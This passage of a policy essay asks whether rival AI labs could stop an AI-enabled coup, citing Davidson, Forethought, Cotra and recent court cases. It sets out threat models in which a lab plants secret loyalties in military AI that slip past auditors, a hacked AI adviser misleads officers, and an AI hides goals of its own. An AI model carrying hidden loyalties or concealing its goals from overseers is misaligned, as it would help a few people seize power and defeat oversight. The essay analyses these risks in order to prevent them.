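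The lead might also not last long enough for a takeover. Davidson puts the period with "one game in town" at about a year, but he expects a takeover to take years. Automated research must eventually slow down as it runs into physical limits, and a rival following the same path would then close most of the gap. A plotter who needed factories and a private army could easily run out of time.

Secret loyalties would suit a short lead much better. Forethought worries that auditors with weaker AI could miss a loyalty that the leading lab had planted in its systems. If that lab became the army's main AI supplier, it might be the only organisation with enough expertise to check those systems. The plotter would need the lead only while planting the loyalty and getting it past the auditors, and could wait to use the loyalty until the army depended on the lab's systems. But waiting would give rivals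 time to catch up, and their stronger AI might then find the loyalty that the first auditors had missed.

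## Whether rival labs could stop a seizure of power

A rival lab with equally good AI is still a company, with no soldiers and no power to arrest anyone. It could warn people about a plot, refuse to supply something the plotter needs, build a check into the systems the plotter depends on, or advise the officers, judges and legislators who resist. Besides good AI, the lab would need to know what is happening, control something that matters to the plot, and have the government's permission to act. How far it meets these conditions depends on who is plotting.

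### A head of state with a loyal army

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described how AI loyal to one person might lead to a coup. In his scenario, tensions with China are rising, and the United States is hurrying to put AI into its armed forces. The president says that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones have always done. Critics warn that this would make a coup possible, but the president has already punished people who pushed back, and gets the policy through. The president can then ignore courts and legislators more and more openly, because robots will clear the streets if people protest.

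This plan does not require better AI than anyone else has. Davidson called the strategy "quite obvious", so the president would not need a brilliant AI adviser to think of it. A rival lab could easily find out, since the president acts in public and claims the legal right to do so, but it would have no control over the robots. Filan suggested that opponents might secretly put their own AI into them. Davidson doubted it, because the government owns the machines and decides what software runs on them. The same problem would arise with an automated government agency, because another lab's AI could criticise the agency's decisions but would have no legal authority to make them.

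Labs might have more influence earlier, when the army is buying its AI, because they could refuse to sell systems that put the president above the law. But competition could help the plotter here. A sole supplier could block the sale by refusing, while five competing suppliers would all have to refuse, and whichever gave in would win the contract. Davidson said that a few companies would be in "potentially quite a weak negotiation position" with the executive.

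Even if some labs hold out and half of the army's robots run on AI that refuses illegal orders, a coup might still succeed. Davidson thought one could succeed if 10% of the robots were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing. He draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that military coups succeed by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already accepted them. To stop the coup, the law-abiding robots would have to intervene, but an army may not want to buy robots that might decide for themselves to fight its commander.

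### A company with secret loyalties

A chief executive who plants secret loyalties in the army's AI has more to fear from competitors. Another frontier lab has the expertise to look for a hidden loyalty and a commercial reason to expose it, but it may not have the access. Forethought thinks auditors should see the inside of the model and its training data, and ideally the training code and the record of changes to it, because the techniques for planting a loyalty may be much easier to spot there. Few labs would show all this to a competitor, so it seems more plausible that an independent auditor would use one lab's AI to examine another's.

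Rivals could also limit the damage from an AI's undetected loyalty. Davidson suggested that one lab's AI could control each robot while another lab's AI had the power to shut it down, so a plotter would have to subvert both. This would also help with robots that stand by during a coup, because the second AI would only have to shut the robot down, not fight anyone.

Buying from several companies does not guarantee such independence. Forethought warns that if all of the army's suppliers relied on AI from a single lab, that lab might be able to subvert everything they produced. Buyers may also all choose the same product, which could make a lab that is only slightly ahead a single point of failure. In one of Forethought's scenarios, several companies sell strategic advice from AI to the army, but most officers use the most capable adviser. Plotters hack it and make it tell everyone that the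 coup already has the army's support.

Some obstacles to a coup have little to do with rival labs. Davidson pointed out that if a copy of a secretly loyal model survives, someone might expose its loyalty years later with a better test. He also doubted that an army would let one general model control its weapons directly. It would more likely use hundreds of specialised systems, and the plotter would need to keep control of them all while contractors reviewed the designs and the army looked for Chinese spies.

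Filan thought a chief executive might also fear the AI itself, since an AI that can hide its loyalty to a person could hide goals of its own. Davidson replied that the company might have good evidence that the AI had no such goals. But he agreed that a plotter would probably want to deploy their AI faster than competitors deployed theirs, and that a company worried about misaligned AI would hesitate to do this.

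### A company with exclusive access alone

A company without secretly loyal AI in the army would have to hack the army's systems or build its own force. Forethought imagines a company that automates its research and then the rest of its work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, then uses the drones against key officials.

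Davidson doubted that exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough on its own for a head of state to seize power. Davidson thought it could be enough if "the more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence are true, for example if superintelligence could quickly design and build decisive weapons in a few automated factories. A company would get exclusive access more easily, because it builds the AI, but it would also need those claims to be true, because it would start with no army and no legal authority.

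The size of the lead matters more here than when the plotter already controls the army's AI. A rival close behind could find and repair many of the same weaknesses in military software, design defences against drones, and tell the government what the leader's AI could probably do, but a rival far behind might be unable to protect even itself. *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (The News International, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive described a possible future in which one company shuts out every competitor and can "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. Such a company could disable its rivals before moving against the state.

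Even a well-informed rival would need the government to act, because a lab can't enter a competitor's robot factory or arrest its owner. It would also have to convince officials that the factory was dangerous, even though the robots had ordinary uses and the warning came from a competitor.

### A head of government allied with a lab

If the head of government joins the plot, that help disappears. The lab supplies the AI, and the head of government supplies legal authority, command of the army and protection from investigators. The government could also favour the lab over its rivals with contracts and chips, or merge the rivals into it. A reader called Linch argued in a comment on Cotra's essay that partial or full nationalisation of AI companies was much more likely than a company overpowering a state, and expected the executive branch to gain a lot of control over the goals that labs give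 their AI.

Rivals would probably know about an alliance, since contracts and mergers are hard to hide, though they might not know its purpose. They could still help the legislature, the courts and the press if the government let them keep selling their best models.

Some rival labs might prefer to join a seizure of power rather than stop it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which a few oligarchs decide American foreign policy and shape public opinion behind the scenes, while voters grow richer and go along with it. Nobody has to stage a coup in this scenario, and the oligarchs could include the owners of several competing labs.

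A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic gives some idea of the pressure a government can put on a lab. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

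According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The worry is reasonable, because a chief executive would need that ability to carry out a coup through secret loyalties. But a lab would also need it to stop a president from misusing its AI, so an army that removes all of its suppliers' influence is better protected against the companies but somewhat less protected against its own commander.

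The case also exposes a weakness in Forethought's proposal that labs write rules against misuse into their government contracts. A government can punish a company that insists on those terms, even though, as Forethought points out, it cannot change them on its own.

The dispute is weak evidence about coups because nobody was trying to seize power, and a government can have ordinary reasons for not wanting a supplier to restrict what its army does. The designation penalised Anthropic for refusing but did not force it to hand over an unrestricted model. The dispute also does not show whether rival labs would hold out under the same pressure. In August a federal court in California had ruled against the government, finding that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

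### How likely these scenarios are

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter by the LessWrong user nonplus (2026), gives the most detailed recent estimates. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Scenarios involving heads of government account for more than half of this risk. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's leader joining forces with a top AI company.

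Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. This figure is fairly low, according to nonplus, mainly because a government can notice when one of its companies is growing too strong and step in. If competition between labs eliminated all of these routes and changed nothing else, about 15% would remain.

Competition could also affect the other routes. For instance, labs that push each other forward may help democracies stay ahead of an autocracy. But foreign labs could do little inside the autocracy itself. Davidson thought Russia and China were already at very large risk of an executive coup, and that refusing to sell them AI would only delay it, because China would eventually develop its own and sell it to other autocracies.

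nonplus reached these percentages by combining overall gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. The 23% also assumes that both assumptions hold. Someone who thought there was an even chance of that would count it as about 12%, and would have to add the risk if either fails.

Davidson gave Filan a 10% estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, and called it "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might require two uncertain steps, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the plan then working. He gave each step a probability of perhaps 40%, which gives 16% for both, and he treated that as roughly the same range as 10%. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the executive. His estimate covers one country and does not assume that anyone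 has solved alignment, so it cannot be used to check the 23%.

The low figure for companies depends on the government noticing in time. The US government has the means to stop a company, but by the autumn of 2026 it had only begun to organise its supervision of the labs. On 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, criticised it for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. About two weeks later, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that a government group called the Super Intelligence Force had held its first meeting. The group commissioned a report on AI risks and asked an official to set up ways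 of reporting incidents.

If the government depends on what labs choose to tell it, rival labs could be useful informants. They know what signs to look for, and they learn about each other from employees who move between companies. But informing only the executive would not help against a plot by the head of government, so the legislature and the courts would need the information as well.

### Remedies and the costs of competition

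Forethought's main remedy for exclusive access is to share AI with several independent parties, whether or not any lab has a close rival. Who should get access depends on how dangerous the capability is:

| Capability | Who should have access or oversight |
|---|---|
| Military research | Several government bodies oversee it, with no wide sharing |
| Cyber offence and defence | People who secure critical systems first, others later |
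| AI research | Lab employees and auditors |
| Political and other strategy | The public if possible, otherwise lab staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

In her interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Hadshar similarly favoured giving several branches of government the best AI. These branches have authority that rival labs lack, since a court can rule against a president and a legislature can cut off funding. However, a determined leader could withdraw their access to the AI. Forethought accepts this, but thinks even removable safeguards would prevent many attempts, because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

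Cotra's rule that labs must sell the models they use internally would directly address the release delays, and it would help even if there were only one frontier lab. But it conflicts with Forethought's advice about dangerous skills. The labs that found weaknesses in widely used cryptography used unreleased models, and the rule would have required them to sell those models to everyone, including attackers. They could sell versions with safeguards, but then insiders with access to the unrestricted versions would keep part of their advantage.

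She also wants labs to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to change this secretly. That would help prevent a coup by a company, regardless of how many labs there were. It would work less well against a president if the law were unclear. Davidson said he could not be confident that the US Constitution, read line by line, would forbid a robot army loyal to the president, though he thought this would violate its intention. Filan raised the opposite worry, that perfectly law-abiding AI could make bad governments impossible to escape. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and Davidson agreed that a naive version of the rule might lock in too much.

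Both of Cotra's proposals require a third party to check that labs comply. She thinks the alternative, keeping several labs equally advanced, would be hard to achieve and would leave each lab less time to make its AI safe. A lab that expects a competitor to overtake it within weeks has a strong reason to cut short its tests for misalignment or hidden loyalties. Competition that lets rivals check each other could therefore also lead to AI that nobody controls.

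Military competition creates a similar problem. Forethought expects rivalry between countries to push armies into deploying autonomous weapons before they have good safeguards, and wide deployment makes singular and secret loyalties much more dangerous. More labs competing for defence contracts would give the army a choice of suppliers, but could also add to the rush to deploy.

Merging the labs into a single project might slow the race, leave more money for safety work and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. But it would also remove the rivals who could audit the project. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a carefully designed central project could still carry less risk of a coup than the largely unregulated situation at the time. He thought several labs would be better still, if all of them were subject to rules on transparency and safety.

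The leading labs could also agree to slow down. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' fears that this would consolidate the largest labs' power just as smaller companies were trying to catch up. But slower progress would keep a lead of a few months from becoming a very large gap in capability. A slowdown that kept three or four labs close together might do more to prevent coups than a faster race with more entrants, as long as the labs did not use their agreement to shut everyone else out.
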